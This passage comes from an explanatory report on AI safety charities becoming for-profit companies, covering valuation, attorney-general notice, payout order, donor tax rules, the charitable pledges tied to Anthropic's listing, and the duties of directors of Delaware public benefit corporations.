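| Shares | A part of the company's future value | They may become worthless, and the charity may be unable to sell them for years |
| Note | A debt, usually with interest | The company may fail before it pays |
| Licence back | The right to keep using the work | No money, and few uses if the staff have left |
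| Revenue share | A percentage of sales | Hard to value before the company has sales |

Giving the charity shares helps when the new company's total value is uncertain. Suppose the software is 10% of what goes into the company, and the charity gets 10% of the shares before investors come in. If the company turns out to be worth $5 million instead of $20 million, the software was worth less in dollars, but 10% is still the right proportion. The valuer still has to estimate how much of the value comes from the code and how much from the people, so the founders' conflict of interest is as strong as before.

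A charity that takes shares in the buyer also has to consider the buyer's legal form. Santos and colleagues advise making the buyer a corporation, because a stake in a limited liability company creates several tax problems. The company's business income can count as the charity's own taxable income and, in a bad case, threaten the charity's exemption. They suggest considering a PBC with a stated benefit close to the charity's purpose, partly because it softens the public reaction. That is a sensible reason for the sellers, but outsiders can learn little from it about how the company will behave.

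### Telling the attorney general

State attorneys general supervise charitable assets and look for sales to insiders below fair value. Santos and colleagues say that when a charity transfers a substantial portion of its assets to a for-profit company, it may have to give notice and get approval in the state where it was formed and in any state where it has a significant part of its operations. California, for example, requires a charity incorporated there to give at least 20 days' notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets.

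The lawyers recommend going to the attorney general early, when the two sides have agreed only on the main terms. If the charity waits until the end, an objection to the price can upset a deal that investors have already signed. A charity that fails to give required notice risks a challenge after the staff have moved and the company has spent the money. Attorneys general also pay attention to jobs, public services and political reaction in their state, so a well-known charity needs a plan for publicity. Written communications with them are usually open to the public.

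### Moving the staff and the intellectual property

Each employee resigns from the charity and accepts an offer from the company, because a charity can't sell its employees. But the sale price reflects the whole business, including its team, so none of it may go to disqualified persons as a reward for moving. The charity can pay its employees a bonus for work they did for it, including work on the sale. The board has to set the conditions in advance and cap the amount, and the bonus can't be a percentage of the price. Shares that the company issues to its founders for future work are separate from the price, as long as the charity has already received full value for what it sold.

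The charity transfers intellectual property by written assignment and can assign only what it owns. It normally owns what its employees write, but contractors and volunteers own their work unless they sign it over, and these research groups often rely on both. In a sponsored project, the employer may be the sponsor rather than the project. If somebody overlooks a contributor, the company may discover the missing assignment when the next investors' lawyers ask for proof of ownership.

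### Agreements between the two bodies

The charity and the company often still need each other after the sale. Santos and colleagues mention intellectual property licences and a transition services agreement, under which one lends the other staff or other resources for a while. For example, a researcher might spend two days a week finishing a grant for the charity while the company uses the charity's office.

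The charity must receive at least fair market value for services as well as assets. If it lets the company use its staff or office for free, it is still transferring charitable resources for less than they are worth, but in smaller amounts and with less scrutiny. A written agreement that sets prices prevents this. It also lets the charity insist that work on its remaining grants is finished after most of the staff have changed employers.

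Apollo may need such an agreement for longer than a few months, because donors still fund part of its governance and research. If they give through the old nonprofit, the nonprofit can make a grant for charitable work or buy research at a fair price, but it can't simply cover the company's costs.

### Deciding what becomes of the charity

A charity that has sold its main project can start new work, or give the proceeds to another charity and close. Closing may itself require notifying a state official or getting the official's consent. Santos and colleagues advise deciding early which to do, because the charity may need to keep some of the staff and assets. If the committee sells everything before deciding, the charity may have money but no staff to use it.

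A charity that keeps shares also has to remain a public charity, which normally means getting at least a third of its support from a broad public. Ought passed this test in the year to February 2023, with 47.5% over five years. A charity that has little activity left and lives on its investments can fall below a third and become a private foundation. A private foundation and its disqualified persons together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A spinout's founders will often hold more than that alone, so the foundation would have to sell nearly all of its stake. Santos and colleagues therefore advise charities to check whether they will have enough activity left to remain public charities.

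### Ought, Apollo and Luthien compared

| | Ought and Elicit, 2023 | Apollo Research, 2026 | Luthien, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided for the charity | Three directors with no interest in Elicit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Valuation | Independent, report undisclosed | By an outside firm, name and report undisclosed | None announced |
| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No sale |
| Payment | Shares, any cash undisclosed | The company paid the assessed value, form undisclosed | None |
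| Notice to an attorney general | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Intellectual property | Ought sold it to Elicit | The company bought the parts it wanted | Founders assigned it directly to the company |
| Staff | Most moved | Numbers undisclosed | Founders work through the company |
| Agreements between the two bodies | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Funders | No public account of what they were told | Told since 2023 that a change was possible | Settled one by one, terms undisclosed |
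| Future of the charity | Minimal operations, may resume if Elicit pays | Will spend its remaining funds on its mission | Undisclosed |

Ought came closest to following the lawyers' procedure. Its board named the three directors who approved the sale: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Lawyers who specialise in nonprofits advised them. Evans became Ought's chief executive in August 2023, so the charity had an officer with no interest in the buyer. Ought's written policy required directors considering a deal with an insider to gather data on whether it was fair, decide without the insider present, and look into alternatives where appropriate.

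But the tax return for the year to February 2023 also describes an arrangement that weakens this independence. Ought had a sole member, Stuhlmüller, who went on to lead Elicit. Members of a charity don't own it, but they can have voting rights much like a shareholder's. Stuhlmüller had the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all of the assets. According to Siviq's copy of the previous year's return, the sole member could also remove directors and change their number. Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, so under these rules Stuhlmüller would have chosen one of the three people who approved the sale.

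If Ought kept these rules until the sale, the buyer's founder could have replaced Ought's directors at any time. Ought hasn't said whether it changed the rules. Even so, there are reasons to think the directors acted independently. Evans and Christiano were on the board by February 2018, long before Elicit was a business. Christiano had also given Ought a grant of his own, which Open Philanthropy mentioned when it recommended $525,000 for the charity. That gave him some reason to want Ought to get a good price. Still, a committee is better protected if, before talks begin, the founder gives up the power to dismiss it.

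Apollo Research could have had a cleaner separation between buyer and seller, because a sponsor's board is normally distinct from the people who run its projects. However, Apollo wrote that "we" hired the valuation firm and "we" bought the intellectual property at the assessed value. It didn't say who acted for the seller, or whether the seller was Rethink Priorities or another nonprofit. The valuation would carry more weight if the seller had chosen the valuer, or at least checked the work. The company also chose which intellectual property to buy, as buyers normally do, but the value of the rest is unknown.

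Luthien avoided these questions by having its founders assign their inventions straight to the company. This works if the founders owned everything they assigned. If the nonprofit paid them to write some of the code, it may have owned that part, in which case the assignment gave away charitable property. Luthien has not published the dates of the work or the founders' earlier agreements with the nonprofit. The value involved is probably small, since the group was young.

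None of the three has announced a price, but Ought's accounts contain some evidence about it. The sale took place in the year to February 2024, and Ought ended that year with total assets of $1,959,355. Any Elicit shares on its books must therefore have been valued at less than $2 million, although Elicit had just raised $9 million. Ought may have entered the shares at a nominal figure, so the price could have been higher. ProPublica shows no income from sales of assets that year, which could mean that Ought recorded no gain or recorded the payment under another heading.

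Two other changes in the accounts are hard to explain from outside. Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million in the year of the sale, though it spent only about $250,000 more than it received, so the other $3.5 million must come from some other entry, perhaps a correction to an earlier year. Then, in the year to February 2025, Ought reported revenue of $8.2 million and expenses of $43,510, and its assets rose to $10.1 million. Donors seldom give that much to a charity that has almost stopped working, so the revenue probably has something to do with Elicit, but Siviq's totals aren't broken down in enough detail to confirm this.

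Funders got different amounts of warning. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) lists a $358,000 grant for general support, published on 6 July 2023, a month before Stuhlmüller stepped down as Ought's chief executive. The description mentions that Ought was building Elicit but does not mention a sale. The institute may have known about the plan privately. If not, it gave general support to a charity without knowing that most of the staff were about to leave.

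When Apollo Research launched in May 2023, it said it would leave its sponsor after 6 to 12 months and might become a PBC. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both made money and increased safety. Apollo said full funding from philanthropic or public sources would be best, and worried that a for-profit would have the wrong incentives. The move took about 32 months. Early donors knew that Apollo might become a company, but they could reasonably have read the announcement as a preference for staying a charity.

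Luthien settled separately with its supporters, which goes further than anything the other two have reported and may be the fairest method for a group with few funders. But outsiders can't tell whether any supporter asked for money back or let the company keep it. This matters because a nonprofit needs a charitable reason to pass unspent grants to its founders' company, just as it does to sell something below value.

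Some of the missing figures may be in public files. A charity that disposes of more than 25% of its net assets has to report it on the IRS's *Schedule N (Form 990)* (2024). The charity must list the assets' fair market value, how that value was determined, who received them, and whether any officer or key employee will work for the recipient. Charities' tax returns are public, so Ought's full return for the year to February 2024 is a good place to start looking for Elicit's price. Any letters Ought wrote to the attorney general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, or California, where it worked, should also be available on request.

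Apollo's price may never appear this way. If Rethink Priorities was the seller, the 25% threshold applies to all of the sponsor's net assets, and one project's software could easily fall below it. The duty to notify an attorney general also depends on how much of the charity is being transferred. A project that leaves a large sponsor can therefore make the same kind of sale as Ought did with much less public reporting. Luthien had no sale to report, but if its nonprofit closes and is large enough to file a full or short tax return, it will have to list on Schedule N who received its remaining assets.

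## Who is paid when the company is sold or listed

A charity that takes shares in exchange for its project, as Ought did with Elicit, normally can't turn them into money until the company is sold or listed on a stock market. How much the charity then gets depends on the kind of shares it holds as well as the number.

### The order of payment

When a buyer pays for a company, the money goes out in this order:

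1. Creditors come first, including banks, suppliers and anyone holding a note from the company.
2. Holders of SAFEs and preferred shares come next. They can take back what they invested, a right called a liquidation preference.
3. Holders of ordinary shares divide whatever remains. These are mostly the founders and staff, and often the charity that sold its project.

Preferred shareholders and SAFE holders can also give up their preference and take a percentage of the price alongside the ordinary shareholders. They do so when the percentage is worth more than their money back.

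If a buyer appears before any priced round, the holder of the SAFE in the earlier example, $100,000 with a $10 million cap, gets the larger of the $100,000 and 1% of the sale price. At a price of $4 million, 1% is only $40,000, so the holder takes the $100,000 back. At $30 million, the holder gets $300,000. The two amounts are equal at $10 million, which is the cap. If the company closes down instead, Y Combinator's *Postmoney Safe with Valuation Cap* gives the holder a claim only to the $100,000, and less than that may be left after creditors are paid.

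A buyer may pay partly in its own shares. The standard SAFE lets the company reduce the holder's cash so that the sale can qualify as a tax-free reorganisation, as long as the holder's total payout stays the same and everyone with equal payment priority is treated the same way. A foundation that invested in a small safety company could therefore end up with shares in a large AI company that bought it.

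When a company lists, its preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones and lose their preferences. The listing itself pays only the company and the shareholders who sell in it. Other shareholders have to sell their shares on the market to be paid, and insiders usually have to wait several months before they can sell most of theirs.

### What a charity with ordinary shares receives

In the earlier example, the company had 10 million shares before it raised $5 million by selling 2.5 million preferred shares at $2 each. Suppose 1 million of the original 10 million were ordinary shares that a charity had accepted for its software. The round reduces the charity's stake from 10% to 8%. The SAFE has become 100,000 preferred shares, or 0.8%, and the seed investors, who bought the new shares, own 20%. The founders hold the other 8.9 million shares.

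The table shows who gets what at four sale prices if the company has no debts.

| Sale price | Seed investors | SAFE holder | Charity | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.1 million | $5 million | $100,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 million | $5 million | $100,000 | $495,000 | $4.4 million |
| $25 million | $5 million | $200,000 | $2 million | $17.8 million |
| $60 million | $12 million | $480,000 | $4.8 million | $42.7 million |

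At a price of $5.1 million, the seed investors take back $5 million, the SAFE holder takes back $100,000, and nothing is left for the charity. At $10 million, the charity gets about 5% of the price, although it owns 8% of the company. It gets its full 8% only at $25 million or more, the valuation at which the seed investors bought. At $60 million, for example, each share is worth $4.80, and the charity gets its full 8% because every investor does better with a percentage than with their money back.

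Debts and later funding rounds raise these thresholds. If the company owes $2 million, the charity gets nothing from a sale at $7.1 million. Suppose the company raises another $20 million at a higher valuation, on the same kind of terms. The preferences now total $25.1 million. A sale at $25 million would have brought the charity $2 million before the new round, but now brings it nothing.

Some investors also negotiate participating preferred shares, which let them get their money back and then share in the rest. If all the preferred shares in the example were participating, the charity would get about $4.4 million from the $60 million sale instead of $4.8 million.

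Although the founders also hold ordinary shares, the charity can rely on them less in AI than in most industries to hold out for a good price. Buyers often want the staff more than the product, and can offer a low price for the company and generous salaries and shares to the staff who move across. The founders then do well, but the investors' preferences use up the sale price, and the charity, which has no staff to offer, gets nothing.

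Before agreeing to the spinout, a charity's committee can ask for the same preferred shares as the investors. It can also take part of the payment in cash or as a note, which ranks with the company's debts. A $2 million note would pay the charity in full if the company sold for $5.1 million, a price at which the charity's ordinary shares would be worthless, but it would pay only $2 million plus interest if the company sold for $60 million. The committee can also check how the two sides converted dollars into shares. If they agree that the software is worth $2 million and issue 1 million ordinary shares because the investors paid $2 each, they underpay the charity, because the investors' $2 also bought a preference that ordinary shares don't have. If a valuer thinks an ordinary share is worth $1, the charity should get 2 million of them.

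If Ought holds its stake in Elicit as ordinary shares and Elicit's investors have the usual liquidation preference, Ought would get nothing from a sale at or below the $9 million that Elicit raised in its first round.

### Who may keep the gain

People often talk about "funders" of a project as if they all stood in the same position when it becomes a successful company. In the $60 million sale they would not:

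| Who put in money or work | What they hold | What the sale brings | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor to the original charity | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| Charity that sold its project | Ordinary shares | $4.8 million | The charity's directors, for its stated purpose |
| Donor who had a charity buy the SAFE | A right to advise the charity | $480,000, paid to the charity | The charity, usually on the donor's advice |
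| Investor who bought the SAFE privately | The SAFE or the shares it became | $480,000 before tax | The investor |

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna have been both donors and investors. According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and received no part of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. They also invested early in Anthropic, and have since moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns.

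Manifund lets donors with much less money take the third position in the table. Because the proceeds return to the donor's Manifund account, the $480,000 could pay for nearly five more investments of the original size. Donor-advised funds can do this too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a fund set up by Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares at the listing.

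Recycling lets a charity use the same money more than once, unlike an ordinary grant. But the donor gets to advise on more money if the investment does well, so a donor who cares about influence has a motive to prefer profitable companies to useful ones.

A private investor can do anything with the gain from a sale or listing. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has also invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he says he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought the plan had failed, because the companies he had backed were still racing ahead. His purpose may have been charitable, but he owns the shares himself and can keep any gain.

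### Why a charity can't pay its donors a profit

The charity doesn't share the $4.8 million with its early donors because of how US tax law treats donations. Donors can deduct only what they give up, so getting something valuable in return reduces the deduction by that value. A payment that buys a right to future profits is an investment and isn't deductible.

The private benefit rules also forbid the charity to share its profits with a donor. A substantial donor, who usually counts as a disqualified person, would have to return the money and pay the 25% tax. The rules for donor-advised funds are stricter. A donor can't take a grant or loan from the fund, and a donor who gets more than an incidental benefit from a grant they recommended owes a tax larger than the benefit.

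Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a charity and the deduction saves the donor $35,000 in tax. The charity buys the SAFE, the company sells for $60 million, and the charity passes the $480,000 it receives to the donor. The donor gets all of the proceeds after a net cost of $65,000, while other taxpayers, who covered the remaining $35,000, get nothing.

Someone who wants the money back can lawfully lend to a charity or buy shares in a company. A lender can collect reasonable interest but gets no deduction for the loan. An investor buys shares with taxed money and can donate them later. If the shares have risen in value, the investor usually avoids tax on the gain and also deducts their market value. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), the law professor Ray Madoff estimated that Elon Musk could save about $7 billion in taxes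 by giving away roughly $10 billion of SpaceX shares through a charitable vehicle. Early investors who succeed and then give therefore get much better tax treatment than early donors to a charity, who deduct only what they gave at the start.

### Impact certificates

Some people in AI safety have tried to give early donors a reward that can only be used for charity. Manifund (2026) argues that donors who spot good projects early should gain influence over later funding, as successful venture investors do. It also complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits in the hope that another will pay, and the project wastes months raising money.

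An impact certificate is one attempt to fix this. The donor makes an ordinary gift and gets a certificate representing a share of the credit for what the project achieves. If the project turns out well, a later funder can buy the certificate. The money goes into the donor's charitable account, so the donor can give it away again but can't keep it.

Austin started Mox, a coworking and events space in San Francisco, at Manifund. Manifund had put in $300,000, which left about two months' running costs. When raising money for Mox, Austin asked people to see a donation as buying an impact certificate at a pre-money valuation of $8 million. Pre-money means before the new donations, so a first gift of $100,000 would buy 100,000 / 8,100,000, or about 1.2% of the credit. Later gifts in the same round would dilute that share, which would not happen under a post-money SAFE.

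For the donor to come out ahead, some later funder would have to value Mox's achievements at well over $8 million and be willing to pay for work already done. The second condition is the difficult one, because a certificate, unlike a company's shares, gives its buyer no right to future profits. A funder who buys it spends money that could have paid for new work, and gets only the hope that other donors will give earlier next time. Austin called a resale extremely speculative and warned that the donation might remain a donation.

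A simpler proposal came up in the discussion of Manifund's essay. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and a large funder later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant goes back to the small funder to use again. At present, a small funder has a reason to avoid any project that the large one will probably support. With repayment, the small funder would look for those projects and help them start sooner. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants work in a similar way. Repayment is easier to run than a market in certificates because nobody has to agree on what a project's impact is worth, but it rewards guessing what the large funder likes.

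### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund illustrates what early donors are missing with Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Manifund's donors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The calculation goes as follows:

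1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in total in 2023.
2. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund cautiously credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The early $143,000 would therefore have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's donors and experts had directed in the programme's whole history.

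Manifund says it assumes that all donations in a year form a single funding round and that each round sells the same fraction of the project's "impact equity". Under these assumptions, the valuation grows in proportion to the money raised, which gives the 53.

But the calculation leaves out dilution. Timaeus raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each round would have shrunk the early donors' stake. If each round sells a fraction f, the return is

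53 × (1 − f)³

A start-up that sells 20% of its equity in each round would return about 27 times the original investment, so the $143,000 would have become $3.9 million, less than the programme's $5.2 million budget. Manifund's claim that this one grant would have paid back the whole programme holds only if the start-up sold about 12% or less in each round.

An early stake in Anthropic grew much less than the company's valuation, mostly because of dilution. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* gives a valuation of $3 billion for the 2022 round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic was worth about 500 times as much when it listed, but the $500 million that FTX invested would have become roughly $37 billion, or 74 times as much, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*.

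The result also depends heavily on the other inputs. If Timaeus deserves 10% of the credit for Resolution, every figure halves. If the 2026 grant bought 40% of the equity while earlier rounds sold 20%, the return falls to about 10. The 2026 grant could easily count as buying a larger share, since it was $160 million and the earlier grants were small.

A more basic problem is that a grant isn't a price. Coefficient Giving's grant was for Resolution's future salaries and computing, so its size reflects how much that work costs and how much money the funder has. Nobody was bidding against Coefficient Giving for a share of Timaeus's past achievements. Manifund also chose Timaeus because it did so well, and says it may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 in these terms, so the average early grant must have returned far less. I would put more weight on a statement in the same essay by Timaeus's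 founder, Jesse Hoogland, that the early money let the group start its research months sooner.

### What Anthropic's listing promised to charity

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Bloomberg's Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that the company sold 956.4 million shares at $83 each and its seven co-founders sold another 23.6 million. Based on share counts in Financial Express, each founder sold about 1.4% of their holding for roughly $280 million.

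Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so the value of the pledge moves with the share price. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $37.8 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts it at $112 billion at the listing price, which agrees with the holdings in the prospectus. When the shares began trading at $111.50, the pledge was worth about $150 billion.

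Such a pledge is normally a statement of intent, and a charity could enforce it only if the donor had signed a binding agreement. No such agreement by the founders appears to be public. However, Financial Express reports that donor-advised funds already hold 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can still vote. The shares were worth about $384 million at the listing price. If Amodei donated them himself, he has given away a little under 2% of his stake.

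Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company inside Anthropic. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace that the fund has no duty to give anything away, not even the 5% a year required of private foundations, and that Anthropic could take the money back.

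Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their pledges. About half the staff take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good" in total, or about $300 billion at the listing valuation. If that total includes the founders' $112 billion and the fund's $75 billion, the employees' pledges and the company's match make up the remaining roughly $113 billion.

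Little of this money can reach charities quickly. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may be very different by then.

Several charities in this field were counting on grants from FTX's Future Fund when FTX collapsed in 2022. The bankruptcy estate sold FTX's Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, so the buyers gained from the stake's later rise to $37 billion. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that Anthropic is a safer source than FTX because employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw the donations back even if the industry crashed. That reasoning covers only money that charities have already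 received, not pledges that donors haven't yet carried out, and David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy notes that very rich people often give modestly in the early years.

Some of the most likely recipients also have a reason to refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI labs.

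### The early philanthropic investors

Anthropic's first investors included several people better known in this field as donors. Tallinn led its $124 million round in 2021, at a valuation of about $461 million. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* says that Moskovitz took part through Open Philanthropy, and that Tallinn didn't expect to make money. The size of Tallinn's stake isn't public, but estimates put his gain in the tens of billions of dollars. He may well spend some of it on the grants he already funds, but he is free to keep it.

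The $500 million stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved is the clearest case of an early investment whose returns should go to charity. Its current value is uncertain because Fortune doesn't date the $500 million valuation. If that figure reflected Anthropic's price in late 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion, the stake could have been worth up to about $4 billion at the listing. If it reflected the early 2025 price of just over $60 billion, the stake could have been worth up to about $12 billion. Dilution and any sales since the valuation would lower both figures.

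According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's listing documents don't individually name investors who own less than 5% and sold nothing in the offering. Amazon and Alphabet are the only large outside shareholders the documents disclose, so a charity or foundation could hold billions of dollars in Anthropic shares without being named.

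## What a public benefit corporation requires of its directors

Elicit, Apollo Research, Luthien, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A charity that accepts shares in such a company, or a donor who sees "PBC" after its name, may expect that legal status to hold the company to its purpose. Delaware law mostly determines how far it does, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Luthien are Delaware companies.

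### The Delaware statute

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation to identify itself as one in the heading of its charter and to name at least one specific public benefit in its statement of purpose. A public benefit, such as preventing harm from AI, is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders' own.

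A company's stated public benefit can be very broad. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure*, Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It is hard to think of a product launch that either wording clearly rules out. A company can also change the wording. Willison (2026) found that the stated benefit in Anthropic's 2021 charter was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

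The directors must run the company "in a manner that balances" the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests, so a board that gives the named benefit a little weight in every decision seems to comply as much as one that gives it a lot.

A director has met the duty to the company and its shareholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition excludes only irrational decisions. This protection is more specific than "good faith", the phrase people sometimes use to summarise it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself make a director interested, so founders can vote on these questions even if most of their wealth is in the company.

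Many companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for honest mistakes, though Delaware doesn't allow this for bad faith or disloyalty. In a PBC, a failure to balance counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder could therefore prove that the board never balanced anything and still recover no damages from the directors.

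At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on the named benefit and on the interests of the people the company affects. The statement covers the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require that. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) contrasts this with the many states that require outside evaluations, a benefit director or officer, or public annual reports. A charity that holds shares in a Delaware PBC gets the statement, but the charity's donors may never see it.

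### Adopting and dropping the form

A company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC), or stops being one, by amending its charter, which requires a proposal from the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) lowered the threshold for both changes from two-thirds in July 2020, and did the same for mergers that have the same effect. It also ended appraisal rights for shareholders of an ordinary company that becomes a PBC. Those rights had let objectors ask a court to value their shares and make the company buy them out.

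At one vote per share, the charity in the earlier example, with 8% of the company, couldn't block a vote to drop the public benefit form under either rule, and the founders, with 71%, could pass one under both. The 2020 change matters more after further funding rounds. If the founders' stake falls to 60%, they can drop the form without other shareholders' votes, which they couldn't have done under the old rule. Venture investors often have a veto over dropping the form, but they can use it to protect their money rather than the purpose. Companies can also add safeguards of their own, such as a charter that requires more than a simple majority.

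Delaware doesn't allow a nonprofit corporation without shareholders to merge with a PBC, so a charity has to transfer its project some other way, usually by a sale.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

The charity with 8% could therefore sue. The SAFE investor couldn't sue before conversion, and afterwards, with 0.8%, would need other stockholders to join the suit. In the largest private companies, meeting the threshold takes a stake worth billions of dollars. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, give June 2026 valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $840 billion for OpenAI, so 2% was worth about $19 billion and $17 billion. Anthropic's listing in November cut its threshold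 to $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the listing price.

Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person cares about the named benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Although Anthropic's and OpenAI's charters refer to humanity, members of the public, including employees, customers and former donors, can't sue to enforce the directors' duties unless they own enough shares. The subchapter gives the attorney general no role. Most shareholders who can sue bought their shares to make money, so they are more likely to complain that the company did too much for the public than too little.

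### The same decision, made both ways

Suppose a PBC that builds AI has named safe AI development as its public benefit. It is about to release a new model when its testers find that the model can break into poorly defended company networks. Fixing this would take three months and cost $200 million in lost sales.

Suppose the directors of a public benefit corporation read a product's test results and sales forecast, ask how a delay would affect customers, and vote to postpone the release. None of them has a stake in a competitor. An investor with 3% of the shares sues, arguing that the risk was small and that rivals took the company's customers in the meantime. The investor will probably lose before trial, because the board was informed and disinterested, and a sensible person could have made the same choice.

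Suppose instead that the directors read the same papers and vote to release the model on schedule, with extra monitoring. They reason that rival models can already do this, that customers will use the model to find holes in their own networks, and that the revenue will pay for safety research. A foundation that bought 3% of the shares because it cared about safety sues, and it will probably lose too, for the same reasons.

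Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance the interests. In this example, the board must weigh the danger but can decide either way. It could lose its special protection if the directors had never looked at the test results, or if the chief executive had voted for the release while due a personal bonus for meeting the date. The shareholder would still have to show a breach of duty.

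According to CNA, OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of its latest model amid security concerns. This is weak evidence about PBCs in general, because OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by requiring the board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. An ordinary company might also have cancelled the release to avoid lawsuits and angry customers.

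### Compared with a charity and an ordinary company

| | Charity | Delaware PBC | Ordinary Delaware corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors serve | The charitable purpose | A balance of shareholders, people affected and the named benefit | Shareholders, with other interests as a means to long-term value |
| Who can receive the profits | No private owner | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| How the purpose can end | Assets stay tied to charitable use | Board proposal and a majority of votes | It has no public purpose to drop |
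| Who polices the purpose | Mainly the attorney general and the IRS | Shareholders above the threshold | Nobody |
| Regular report | Public tax return, usually every year | Statement to shareholders every two years | None on public benefit |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is much closer to an ordinary company than to a charity. A charity that abandons safety research still has to use its money for a charitable purpose, while a PBC can become an ordinary company and keep all its assets.

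The directors of an ordinary company could also have delayed the model. Weiss points out that they may protect outsiders if they believe this is good for shareholders in the long run, and an unsafe product can bring lawsuits, regulatory action and bad publicity. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed director who has no conflict. To win, a shareholder would have to show bad faith or waste, meaning an utterly irrational decision. Some scholars think the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is practically unenforceable unless directors admit to putting someone else first.

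Start-up directors have even more protection. Investors can promise in advance not to bring certain claims, within limits that courts enforce. Venture capitalists also seldom sue founders, because other founders would hear of it and might refuse their money. Weiss therefore thinks the fear of greedy shareholders, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used to justify their special structures, is largely overstated.

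The PBC form matters more when the company is for sale. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Gadinis imagines directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. They would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC could have weighed their doubts about the buyer against the price.

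### The first ruling on a sale

Until 2026 there was almost no case law on the duties of PBC directors, and the online marketplace Etsy gave the legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) gives a detailed account.

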